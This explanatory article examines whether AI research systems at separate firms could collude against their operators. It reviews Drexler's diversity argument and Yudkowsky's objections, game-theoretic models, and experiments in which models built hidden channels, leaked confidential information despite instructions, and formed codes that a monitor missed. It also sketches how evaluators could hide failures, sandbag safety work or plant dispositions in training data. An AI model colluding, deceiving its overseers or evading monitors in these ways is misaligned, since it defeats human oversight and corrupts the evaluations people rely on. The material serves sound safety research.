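# Collusion among automated AI research systems in different organisations

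## The claim that separate AI research services are safer

Collusion among automated AI research systems is cooperation that their operators did not intend and would not accept. AI systems now help build new AI systems, and developers also use AI systems to check that work. A checker that cooperates with the system it checks is worthless as a check. One proposed protection is to give each system a bounded job, make the systems different from one another and limit the contact between them, which should make a conspiracy hard to start and easy to break. Dividing the jobs among separate companies, each with its own staff, data, logs and goals, seems an obvious way to achieve this separation.

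The argument draws mainly on K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that collusion among highly capable AI systems would be fragile and easy to avoid. He did not propose separate companies as the remedy, and extending his argument to that proposal requires some care.

### One project, five suppliers

An AI research service is an AI system that does a bounded part of AI research. It takes a task and some materials and returns a product. Suppose a software company wants a new coding model, which it also plans to use later for AI research. It splits the project among five suppliers, each running its own AI system.

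The data supplier's system collects, writes and filters the examples the model will learn from. The code supplier's system writes the training program, which shows the model those examples and adjusts its parameters after each batch. The experiment supplier's system tries out settings on small models, recommends a configuration, launches the full training run and watches it for faults. The evaluation supplier's system tests whether the trained model writes correct code and whether it does things it should not, such as deleting files without permission. The security supplier's system checks the code, data and access rights for weaknesses and signs of tampering. The client's staff set the goals, read the reports and decide whether to release the model.

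Systems of this kind partly exist. In September 2026 the AI developer OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the agents' unaided success at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for inference code, the software that runs a finished model. At the rival developer Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR found models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed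 up its own development?*

On those figures, the experiment supplier's system could monitor a run mostly by itself, while people would still have to redo much of the code supplier's work. But both companies use their own models for their own research, so the five-supplier project is a simplified picture of an industry in which work is divided less neatly.

### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general AI capability comes from many task-focused services, including services that develop new AI. It was an alternative to a picture then common in AI safety, in which a single agent with its own goals repeatedly rewrites its own code to become more capable. Drexler began by arguing that progress in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, which does not require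 a machine that improves itself.

Drexler then divides AI research into tasks such as developing training algorithms, developing benchmarks, architecture search (the search for better network designs) and chip design. These tasks are loosely coupled, and none of them requires competence at everything. Researchers produce components and methods; developers combine these into a system, train it against task-specific measures, and revise it based on the results. Systems that build AI systems are also products of this process, so better builders can produce still better builders. The technology as a whole can therefore improve recursively without any single system modifying itself. Over time, people move from implementation to describing tasks and judging results. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that agents are products in this picture and are not central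 to it.

The five-supplier project fits the description closely. Current AI fits it less well in one respect, because five services may not be five different systems. A single general language model can now fill all five roles, with a different set of instructions for each.

Fast automation raises the worry that competition will push people out of the research process, leaving nobody to notice when something goes wrong. Drexler responds by distinguishing participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means working inside the research loop, where a person can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows, resource use and the capabilities of what the research produces, so that someone can step in. He argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the loop, so basic research can run fast without giving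 up either guidance or monitoring.

In the example, the client's staff would stop reading code but would still choose goals and read evaluations. An AI system produces those evaluations, and at that speed AI systems would also have to do most of the monitoring. Drexler welcomes AI-based monitoring and holds that collusion need not defeat it. His case for fast automated research therefore depends partly on his argument about collusion.

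That second case begins from ordinary engineering practice. Teams that build complex systems compare rival proposals, send them out for independent review, and set a red team to attack what a blue team defends. Drexler points out that each of these measures depends on independent contributors. He contrasts this with an argument that several general agents of the classic kind would be effectively equivalent, because they would share knowledge, objectives and ways of deciding, and that their checks on one another would therefore fail. A services model can supply the diversity that he calls essential to independent checks. By the same reasoning, separate ownership is a weaker safeguard if the separately owned services turn out to be alike.

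### From diverse systems to separate firms

Drexler's claim about collusion concerns only superintelligent "oracles", systems that answer questions. He supposes that each may have an incentive to deceive, but argues that a designer can still get trustworthy answers from a set of them by giving them different capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles. Some propose answers and others criticise them, and any one critic could spoil a joint deception. He assumes that developers can build systems this competent and can control what information enters them during development and use. His 2019 list of conditions does not include limits on communication between the systems. Constrained communication appears in his later reworking of the passage, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which includes comments from 2025.

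Drexler claims that designers can build an arrangement of AI systems that do not collude. He does not claim that every collection of separate systems will behave that way, and he allows that some configurations could produce unexpected kinds of harmful behaviour.

Drexler says little about companies. He considers automated research compatible with both a centralised and a decentralised industry, and he mentions that dividing complementary capabilities across organisations could help to establish transparency and interdependence between them. He does not present this division as a defence against collusion, but extending his argument in that way seems reasonable. Firms hold different data, hide their methods from competitors, keep outsiders off their networks, and may profit from exposing a rival's bad work. These conditions favour the diversity and limited contact that his argument requires.

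But the extension also changes the problem, because research services write code and data that persist and pass them to one another for weeks, whereas an oracle is finished once it answers a question. Drexler's designer picks components for their differences, but nobody does this in a market, and five suppliers could all rent the same model. Organisational separation could make collusion harder to arrange but also harder to detect. A single developer that owned all five services could read every log and rerun any step, while separate firms would each hold only part of the evidence and might refuse to share it.

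### What counts as collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) takes the usual definition of human collusion from the economists Chassang and Ortner, in which several actors deviate together from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. This definition is hard to apply to AI systems because it is often unclear what a system gains. An online essay, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, adopts the definition in its title and cites a similar one from 2025, "undesirable cooperation". One commenter objected that the dictionaries agree on a simpler definition, a secret agreement. A reply pointed to an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had planned. Investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to evade human detection, but people still called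 it collusion.

Cooperation between the systems, whether secret or open, is collusion if the operators neither intended it nor would accept it. If the evaluation system sends the code system a list of failed tests so that it can fix the bugs, that is an ordinary handover, but sending the tests in advance, against the wishes of its own supplier and the client, is collusion, even in plain text that anyone could read. If the managers of the two suppliers had agreed on the leak, the systems would be carrying out a human fraud, which is a different problem. Two systems that miss the same flaw because both learned from the same faulty data have not cooperated, though the client is no better off than if they had.

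### What research systems could collude about

Evaluations are the obvious target for collusion. The evaluation system can pick tests that the model will pass, or hide a dangerous failure in a good average score. The result will look more convincing if the data system has secretly added the test answers to the training examples, and the client, seeing a good report, releases the model.

Withholding a finding takes less effort. Suppose the experiment system notices that the model behaves better whenever its input looks like a test, but leaves this out of its report. The security system sees the same pattern in the logs and leaves it out too, so both have withheld the finding without writing anything false.

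Collusion is even easier to hide in safety work. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If so, these systems would help build the filters and monitors that restrain later models, and they could deliberately do it badly. As long as agents fail three times out of four at work like inference code, a deliberate failure looks much like any other, and the client has little reason to investigate if the evaluation system reports that the task was hard.

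Traits that pass into successor models affect more than the current project. The data system might write training examples that reflect one of its own dispositions, such as trusting reports from other AI systems. The new model might then learn this disposition without the evaluation system testing for it. Because the client plans to use the new model for AI research, the services that build the next model would have the disposition too.

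### What collusion across firms needs

To collude across companies, AI research systems need a shared aim, a way to recognise partners, a way to communicate or to coordinate without communicating, and no defector able to stop them. These conditions overlap with factors that researchers already suspect matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interacting AI systems, has called for general results on how agents' similarity, number, objectives and forms of communication make collusion easier or harder.

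AI systems can share an aim without malicious intent, and only for the length of one project. If the client pays all five suppliers when it releases the model, and each supplier has trained its system to favour whatever earns the fee, all five systems may favour release.

Colluding systems need to recognise willing partners because approaching the wrong one exposes the scheme. The data system has to judge, perhaps from a few files and reports, whether the evaluation system at another firm would cooperate. Two copies of the same model might guess well, but systems with nothing in common have less information to base a guess on.

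AI systems from different suppliers might exchange messages through anything that passes between the suppliers, such as a dataset, a comment in the code, or the order of items in a test report. A route that was not meant to carry messages is called a covert channel, and hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. The systems may also be able to collude without exchanging messages. In this tacit collusion, each system anticipates the others or reacts to them. For example, the evaluation system passes a doubtful model because it expects the security system to pass it too, and the security system reasons the same way.

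A defector is a system that refuses to join the scheme or reports it to humans. It is effective only if its refusal wrecks the scheme, or if somebody receives the report, believes it and can act on it. Colluders do not need loyalty to keep cooperating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* notes that in models of repeated games, collusion is under some conditions an equilibrium among self-interested agents, meaning that none of them gains by breaking away alone.

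The number of possible defectors matters, but less than their independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the five systems has an 80% chance of joining a scheme, and that a single refusal would expose it. If the systems decide independently, the scheme survives with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If all five run on the same model and always decide alike, it survives with a probability of 80%, so the four extra suppliers give the client no added protection. If the scheme needs only the data and evaluation systems, and the other three would never notice it, it survives 64% of the time even when the systems decide independently.

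## The theoretical case for and against collusion between separate systems

Drexler's argument rests on a list of conditions that make collusion easier or harder for any group of actors. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives the fuller version of the list, with six pairs of conditions. Separation between firms ensures only some of the conditions that disrupt collusion.

| What helps collusion | What disrupts it | What separation between firms does |
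|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Adds actors, though a scheme may need only two |
| Partial collusion is enough | Any defector ruins the scheme | Nothing by itself |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Separates objectives better than histories |
| Free communication | Communication through limited channels | Closes direct channels but not the products |
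| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Hides internal work but leaves the repetition |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Little shared knowledge of them | Helps as long as firms keep their methods secret |

### Drexler's conditions applied to separate firms

Splitting the project among five firms gives the client at least five systems, but some schemes need only two, and adding firms creates more chances for such a pair to form. Five systems make 10 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. In an online discussion of Drexler's list, one commenter offered dictators as a counterexample, saying that new rulers purge their inner circles because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both seem right, but about different schemes. A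 larger circle makes it easier to find the number of supporters a coup needs, but a secret that any member can expose gets harder to keep as more members share it.

How easily defectors can disrupt collusion therefore matters more than the number of systems. Drexler's designer makes this easier by appointing several critics to examine the same answers. Five firms with five different jobs don't provide that check, because only the evaluation supplier runs the tests, and its system can hide a failure by not reporting it. The client would have to pay two or three firms to do the same evaluation, and hold back the release whenever one of them objected.

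Separation helps keep the systems' objectives different, because each firm trains and instructs its system for its own job, but it does not guarantee different training histories. Suppliers may rent the same base model, the pretrained model from which a developer makes a finished one, and even rival base models learn from much of the same public text, as another commenter pointed out. The experiments on models that share training origins bear on how alike this makes their behaviour.

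Company networks block most direct contact between the systems, but the systems might still communicate covertly through the products they exchange. Drexler advised connecting components sparsely and thinking about each connection. A client could, for instance, let the evaluation system see the finished model but none of the data supplier's notes. He also suggested denying the systems a shared clock, which makes it harder for them to coordinate the timing of their actions. A research project gives them a rough clock anyway, since each system can infer from a handover what stage the work has reached. Drexler called how to train systems against steganography (hiding messages in other content) an interesting question, but left it open.

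Drexler prefers single decisions by systems without memory, because a fixed model that answers one question at a time cannot reward or punish a partner later. Research suppliers, by contrast, sell agents that may keep notes for weeks, under contracts that the client may renew. But firms hide their internal work, so each system sees little of what the others do apart from their products. A client could also require suppliers to restart their systems for each task, though the project files would still contain a history of earlier tasks.

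Separation is probably most effective at preventing common knowledge, meaning facts that every system knows, knows that the others know, and so on. The evaluation supplier has good commercial reasons to keep its tests, instructions and choice of model secret. The data system would therefore have to guess whether the evaluation system was willing to collude, and the evaluation system would have to guess what the data system had guessed. This protection would weaken quickly if suppliers advertised which model they ran.

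### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose each of n systems in a scheme has an independent 0.05 probability of reporting it. The probability that none of them reports it is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.36 for 20 systems and 0.006 for 100. With 100 systems, the client would almost certainly hear about the scheme. Drexler's approach is attractive because it requires little reliability from any single system.

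Copies that always decide alike count as one informant, as in the earlier example of five suppliers, so the probability that they all stay silent remains 0.95. Many real arrangements would fall between this case and full independence. If the 100 systems run on four base models, and systems on the same model always decide alike but independently of the other groups, the probability is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Adding another 100 systems on the same four models would not change it.

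Systems built on different models can also fail together. Suppose the client thinks two possibilities are equally likely: either each system independently has a 5% chance of reporting the others, or today's training methods produce systems that never report one another. The probability that 100 different systems all stay silent is then about 0.5, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 0.5. To lower it further, the client would have to learn more about how such systems behave.

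If the client believes only half of the reports it gets, the effective chance of detection falls to 0.025 per system, and the scheme goes undetected with a probability of 0.60 for 20 independent systems and 0.08 for 100. If the client believes every report, false alarms become a problem. When each of 100 systems independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest project, the client will hear at least one 63% of the time, so a rule that stops the project at the first objection would stop most honest projects.

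In the discussion, Drexler accepted that copies of a system might support one another's deceptions even when they receive different inputs, and that for some purposes a designer must treat them as a single source of information. He thinks some safeguards still work on copies. Restricting their communication blocks any plan that depends on new shared information, and an auditor can rerun a system from a saved state, many times and with changes, to see how it would have behaved in other circumstances. Separate ownership makes the second safeguard harder to use, because the supplier under suspicion owns the saved state.

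### Selfish systems that deal with each other repeatedly

The defector calculation treats reporting as a matter of chance, whereas economists usually ask when a selfish party would gain by defecting. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the standard condition for collusion among firms that sell the same product, have the same costs and compete repeatedly. These firms can keep the price high without exchanging messages, because each expects that a price cut would start a price war.

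Suppose n firms split a collusive profit of π equally in each period, so that each earns π/n. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A firm that keeps to the high price forever earns (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(n(1 − δ)). A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit π once, then earns nothing because of the price war. Keeping to the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting if π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

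Two firms therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9. As the number of firms grows, each one's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same, which supports Drexler's first condition. But the threshold never reaches 1, so in this model any number of firms can collude if they are patient enough.

Collusion is also easier to sustain when firms deal with each other often. If two firms meet every T periods, they can sustain it only if their discount factor per period, δ, is at least 0.5^(1/T). At δ = 0.9, they can collude if they meet every six periods but not if they meet every seven. Rare, large orders make cheating more tempting and delay punishment, and Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk. AI research services might exchange files many times a day, which on this reasoning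 favours collusion.

Noise makes collusion harder to sustain. In one version of the model, demand sometimes vanishes by chance, with probability μ, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it. Two firms can then sustain collusion only if their discount factor δ is at least 1/(2(1 − μ)). At μ = 0.25 this threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and once μ reaches 0.5 no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Among AI research systems, the honest failures that can hide sabotage from the client could also hide one system's betrayal from the other colluders.

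These numbers transfer only loosely to AI services. The condition assumes that a cheater captures the entire profit, whereas an AI system's payoff for reporting a scheme depends on its training or its operator's instructions. The condition also assumes a punishment, and it is unclear how the data system could punish an evaluation system at another firm for exposing it, particularly if the client then dismissed the data supplier. It is also unclear what a discount factor means for a system that starts each task without memory. Training over many rounds might produce a model that behaves as if it were patient, which experiments with pricing algorithms explore, but nobody could calculate that patience from an interest rate, as they could a firm's.

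Even where the condition holds, it shows only that collusion could last once it had started. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that the same game has other equilibria, including ordinary competition in every period, and that theory does not predict which one firms will reach. They also consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because firms cannot easily monitor one another's projects and the results are uncertain and slow to arrive. That judgement is about companies coordinating their innovation strategies. It offers limited reassurance about AI systems that receive and check each other's files within hours, because they face much less delay.

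### Cooperation without communication

A designer who allows only single decisions removes the threat of later punishment, which sustains collusion in the price-war model. The main objection to Drexler is that very capable systems would not need that threat to collude.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, argued that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code, or about the range of code the others might be running. Twenty superintelligences with different goals would then naturally cooperate with one another and exclude humanity, since humans cannot reason reliably about such code. In the discussion with Drexler, he sketched how each system might decide whether to cooperate. It would simulate a range of systems it could be facing, estimate how far they would cooperate,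 and cooperate itself if the estimate passed a threshold.

An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that AI systems could conspire even when human supervision stops them from striking a deal. On its account, each system knows how every other sufficiently intelligent system thinks. If one decides to conspire and divide the gains honestly, it can conclude, rather than merely hope, that the others will decide the same, because the same reasoning produces all of their decisions.

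Game theorists have made this idea precise for computer programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In a single round, two selfish players therefore both defect. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects, both programs cooperate. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, and the player who switched would get at most the payoff for mutual defection.

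Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players' strategies could produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Mutual defection is one such outcome, so, as with the price war, the theory shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it.

The result needs strong assumptions. The players write in an agreed language, each program can read the exact text of the other, every program is certain to finish, and the computer runs the same text it compared. Two programs that do the same thing but differ by one character would not cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes this weakness with agents that use the logic of provability. Roughly, such an agent cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate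 with it, which lets different programs cooperate without becoming exploitable. The agents still have to read each other's source code.

AI research services in different firms are a long way from meeting these assumptions. A language model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical parameters, and on instructions and files that outsiders cannot see. Suppliers often keep the parameters secret, and nobody can yet prove much about them. But a system does not need to read its partner's code if it can run the partner. If both suppliers rent the same commercial model, the data system might be able to query that model, describe the evaluation system's job and see how it responds. A system that recognises a copy of itself comes close to Tennenholtz's simplest program, and doing so takes no extraordinary intelligence. This shortcut would be less reliable if the suppliers used different models,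 but using different companies would not make it less reliable if they all ran the same model.

Yudkowsky limits his own argument. In his example, one AI system designs nanotechnology and another, with different goals, checks the design. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that lets the design through, and the checker verifies this commitment by reasoning alone. According to *AGI Ruin*, human-level intelligences could not do this. In the discussion, Yudkowsky also allowed that developers could get relatively weak systems into a state of non-cooperation, but he doubted whether such systems could do anything important enough before stronger ones arrived. Drexler thought they could, for instance by designing and testing defences against later systems.

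A second version of the nanotechnology example seems more relevant to AI research, because AI research services routinely build AI systems. In this version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a sufficiently capable checker can see that the new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker needs no special theory of rational choice, because the new system is built to give it its share. Similarly, the data system could write examples that make the next model favour both the data system and the evaluation system that approved them, so neither would have to trust the other's promises. The evaluation system would have to recognise what effect the examples would have, which is difficult even for the people who commission such data. If it could recognise the effect, it would also be well placed to report it.

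Drexler anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. He argued that if superintelligent systems could infer from scant information that others like them existed, they would also infer that unlike systems existed, some of them acting as judges and competitors, and would conclude that joint deception was risky or infeasible. That follows only if the judges would expose them. Yudkowsky expects the judges to join in, so the two mainly disagree about what a judge with different goals would gain by joining the deception or exposing it.

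### Whether the systems' interests conflict

One participant in the discussion argued that unaligned systems have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans. If each wants to remake the universe in its own way, only one can succeed, so any alliance will last only until one member is strong enough to overpower the others. Yudkowsky answered that cooperation does not depend on similar goals, because two systems can both gain from some arrangement unless they want exact opposites or something equally unusual.

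Another participant worked through the reasoning, and Yudkowsky endorsed it. Suppose getting the universe is worth 1 to a system, and losing it to another system or being switched off by humans is worth 0. If the two systems refuse to cooperate and humans switch both off, each gets 0. If they cooperate against the humans and then toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5. Each wants to win the toss, but both prefer the toss to being switched off. They would be indifferent between the two only if each counted the other's victory as a loss of 1, since the toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

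The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that humans are the two systems' common threat. The first participant replied that humans are just another player, so a system might as easily ally with them against a rival. Systems that shared human aims even in part could form the core of such an alliance. Someone else observed that humans would stop using a system that they caught deceiving them, so each conspirator has a reason to tell the truth before another does. Yudkowsky answered that humans cannot model the systems well enough to join agreements that depend on mutual modelling. That may be true of superintelligences, but with research services, people have cruder tools that do not require such modelling. They decide which systems to retrain, pay for or keep running, and a developer can train a system to expect a reward for a confirmed report.

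Research services also have much narrower interests than the rulers of a universe. Instead of paying every supplier on release, the client could pay the security supplier for each confirmed fault, which would set it against the others. One participant proposed the same thing for superintelligences, asking why designers could not give some systems the goal of attacking the others' work. Yudkowsky thought that giving systems exactly opposed goals would take far more control over goals than present training methods allow, while another participant thought goals were easy to invert. Reversing a reward is easy, but a system trained on the reversed reward may not come to want the opposite. Under a fee for each confirmed fault, the code system could also plant small faults for the security system to find, and both could ignore a large one.

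Yudkowsky also objected that systems that watch one another have to think about minds and deception, as they would need to do to conspire. He would prefer a system that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds. This is hard to apply to AI research, because the evaluation and security systems cannot do their jobs without thinking about how another system might deceive them. The code system might be able to do some of its work under this restriction.

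### What each side would have to prove

Drexler did not accept Yudkowsky's picture as an argument against his proposal. He wrote that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". He claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion, so describing one that would not does not refute him. His 2019 report cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that the case for robust collusion makes many implicit assumptions, and that he had seen no explicit argument whose assumptions he could assess. Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that a formal proof was unlikely, and agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector. He doubted that developers could find such a set with current training methods, which produce systems whose workings nobody can read.

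Drexler seems right about the logic. Neither program equilibrium nor the theory of repeated games shows that collusion is inevitable, since both also allow non-cooperation. But a client needs to know more than that some safe arrangement exists. One commenter made this point about copies, saying that collusion between them was reasonably likely, that nobody yet knew how to prevent it, and that researchers should consider this when choosing which approaches to pursue. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, a later post by Drexler, likewise granted that collusion is not guaranteed but added that it is not ruled out. Abandoning the use of AI systems to check one another would require showing that such checks always fail, but a client who wants to rely on five particular suppliers needs evidence about those five.

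A comment on davidad's post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* takes a middle view. The post, which davidad has since marked as largely outdated, proposes separate AI components for modelling the world, planning and acting, with human review and formal checks between them. Drexler had convinced the commenter that collusion could be made very unlikely, but the commenter thought this would take careful design and large ensembles. For an unconstrained two-player game, the commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became more capable. The commenter's example of such a game was AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

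In both calculations, collusion is easier to sustain with fewer systems. If each system independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the probability that all stay silent is 0.90 for two systems and 0.36 for twenty. In the price-war model, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.95 for twenty. Neither result shows that collusion between two very capable systems becomes almost certain, which remains a conjecture. Debate may be a poor example of such collusion, because opposed rewards should make colluding harder for two debaters than for two suppliers that both profit from a release.

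The middle view suggests that organisational separation alone is not enough to prevent collusion. Although the project has five suppliers, much of it consists of pairs rather than an ensemble, with one firm's system doing the work and another firm's system checking it. To get an ensemble, the client would have to replace its one evaluator with perhaps twenty, running on different base models and without access to one another's verdicts, at about twenty times the cost.

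davidad does use a large ensemble, to estimate the state of the world, partly because it makes it harder for components to collude in falsifying the estimate. But his design also limits what untrusted systems can affect. AI systems supply shortcuts to a formal checking program, and a bad shortcut can make the check slower but cannot make it wrong. Where a client can use such a check, collusion has much less to achieve. The code system could prove that a program meets an exact specification, for instance, and a small trusted program could verify the proof regardless of who had colluded in writing it. Nobody has an exact specification of a language model that behaves well after its release. For that judgement the client still depends on evaluators, and has to find out for itself whether they are independent.

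## Experiments on hidden messages between models

A client that relies on several evaluators needs to know whether they could be exchanging hidden messages in the files that pass between suppliers. Since 2024 several groups have measured how well language models send, read and detect such messages. The results depend heavily on whether the models had a code to start with.

### What a hidden message needs

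In steganography, a sender hides a message in content, a receiver extracts it, and an observer who sees the same content tries to tell whether it holds a hidden message. In the standard illustration, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a guard reads. Encryption alone would not help them, because the guard would stop any letter he could not read.

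To read a hidden message, the receiver must have something that the observer lacks. In the usual schemes for language models, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), the sender and receiver agree beforehand on functions for embedding and extracting messages, and they share a secret key, the same model and the same prompt. Research services at two firms might well run the same model, but they would have no key or agreed functions unless someone supplied these or the services worked out a substitute.

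Christian Cachin gave the usual measure of how well a message is hidden. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and Q the distribution of texts that carry messages. Detectability is the relative entropy between the two, ε = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all possible texts x. If ε is zero, the distributions are identical, and an observer who sees only the texts can do no better than guess. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, used a standard inequality to show that a detector with a false alarm rate of α catches messages at a rate of at most α + √(ε/2), whatever method it uses.

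Suppose the data system uses a harmless feature of the data supplier's reports to tell the evaluation system whether to pass the new model. In this invented example, the feature takes one form in 60% of ordinary reports and another in 40%, but the data system uses the two forms equally often to signal yes or no. Then ε = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate could catch at most 11% of these messages. Repeated signalling is much easier to detect. If the system did this in 50 independent reports, ε would add up to about 1 and the maximum detection rate would rise to 72%.

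The message in this example is one bit long. Choosing among N options takes log₂N bits, so the two systems would need 2 bits to pick one of four safety tests to skip, and about 10 bits to pick one of a thousand. Leaking the answers to a thousand test questions with four options each would take 2,000 bits. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a dense channel, which carried one bit in every token (a word or part of a word), and a sparse channel, which carried one to four bits in a whole response. The dense channel could carry all the answers in eight responses of 256 tokens, while the sparse channel would need at least 500 responses. But a single sparse response could settle a pass-or-fail verdict. Limiting how much the systems can send therefore protects test answers far better than it protects the decision to pass or fail a model.

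### Early tests on GPT-4

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) describes the threat in general terms. Several agents communicate over channels that a monitor can read. Each agent has a main goal, such as increasing the value of a portfolio, and limits on how it may pursue that goal, such as not committing fraud. If colluding helps with the main goal and the agents are penalised only when the monitor catches them, hidden collusion scores higher than either honest work or open collusion. This can result from training on an objective that leaves out something the designer cared about, even if the agents have no wish to deceive anyone.

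The researchers tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one set of tests, each model had to choose the same scheme for hiding messages as a copy of itself, without communicating or agreeing on a code beforehand. GPT-4 matched its copy about 56% of the time on simple schemes and about 16% on complex ones. In group tests with an overseer, GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages undetected about 26% of the time. Without tools, GPT-4 could not carry out the key-based encryption that the more secure schemes require.

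In a case study, researchers gave GPT-4 inside information about a company and several instructions not to share it. The model at first refused to give a user advice based on that information. When the researchers supplied background knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked, the model passed the information on despite the instructions.

Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not use advanced steganography, and that monitoring together with ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. They also warned that GPT-4 was a large improvement on earlier models. All the GPT-4 agents came from the same developer, so the tests did not measure how easily models from different companies would agree on a scheme.

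### Building a channel and agreeing on one

By 2026 the technical difficulty had largely gone. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a computer to run code on and told it to build a hidden channel whose output no efficient test could distinguish from the model's normal output. The experiment assumed that the sender and receiver already shared a secret key, and that the monitor could read the agent's output but not watch it use its tools. The agent succeeded both when it was given a research paper on the subject and when it had to find the paper on the web. In another test it hid a working channel inside the code of an existing multi-agent system, and a second copy of Opus 4.6 failed to find it. The researchers ran very few trials, so the results show that the model can do this but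 not how reliably.

Agreeing on a scheme was much harder. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, asked Anthropic models to plan how to communicate with a partner they could not consult. They collected 100 plans per model in each of eight settings and calculated how often two randomly chosen plans would match. The settings varied in whether the scheme had to be undetectable, whether the partners shared a secret key or had access to public keys, and whether the model was told what its partner knew.

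The models often picked the same broad type of scheme, and more capable models generally matched more often. The smaller Haiku model also did well, probably because it had fewer schemes to choose from. But a receiver with one wrong setting usually recovers nothing. As an invented example, if two systems chose the same scheme 60% of the time and then matched on each of five settings 70% of the time, they would agree completely in only about 10% of cases (0.6 × 0.7⁵). In every test condition that required an undetectable scheme, the estimated rate of complete agreement was zero. Rippin and colleagues caution that a larger sample might have produced some matches, and that the models had no tools in this part of the study. Two different models would presumably match less often than two copies of one model, but the study did not test this.

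### Codes that form during the work

Agents that interact repeatedly can develop a code without agreeing on one in advance. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of models. The sender saw one of four secret values and chose one of four summaries of the same public report. The receiver guessed the value, and both then learned only whether the guess was right. Neither model received a code or further training, and the sender had instructions to keep the value confidential. After 24 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% accuracy, compared with 25% expected by chance. Six of the nine model pairings did better than chance.

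A second experiment more closely resembled an exchange between firms. The sender worked for a security provider and knew which of four network connections was malicious. The receiver worked for a customer and had to block one of them. Each round, the sender wrote an update of 12 to 20 words on a public report, again under instructions to keep its finding confidential, and a monitor read the update before delivery. The pair scored a point whenever the receiver blocked the malicious connection. The receiver and the monitor were always Sol, and each sender played ten games of 60 rounds.

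| Sender | Developer | Final updates delivered | Findings the receiver identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 80.0% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The monitor approved every final update from Sol. A receiver with no memory of earlier rounds identified only 26.2% of the findings from the same updates. The messages therefore meant little to anyone who had not taken part in the exchange, including the monitor, which judged each update separately.

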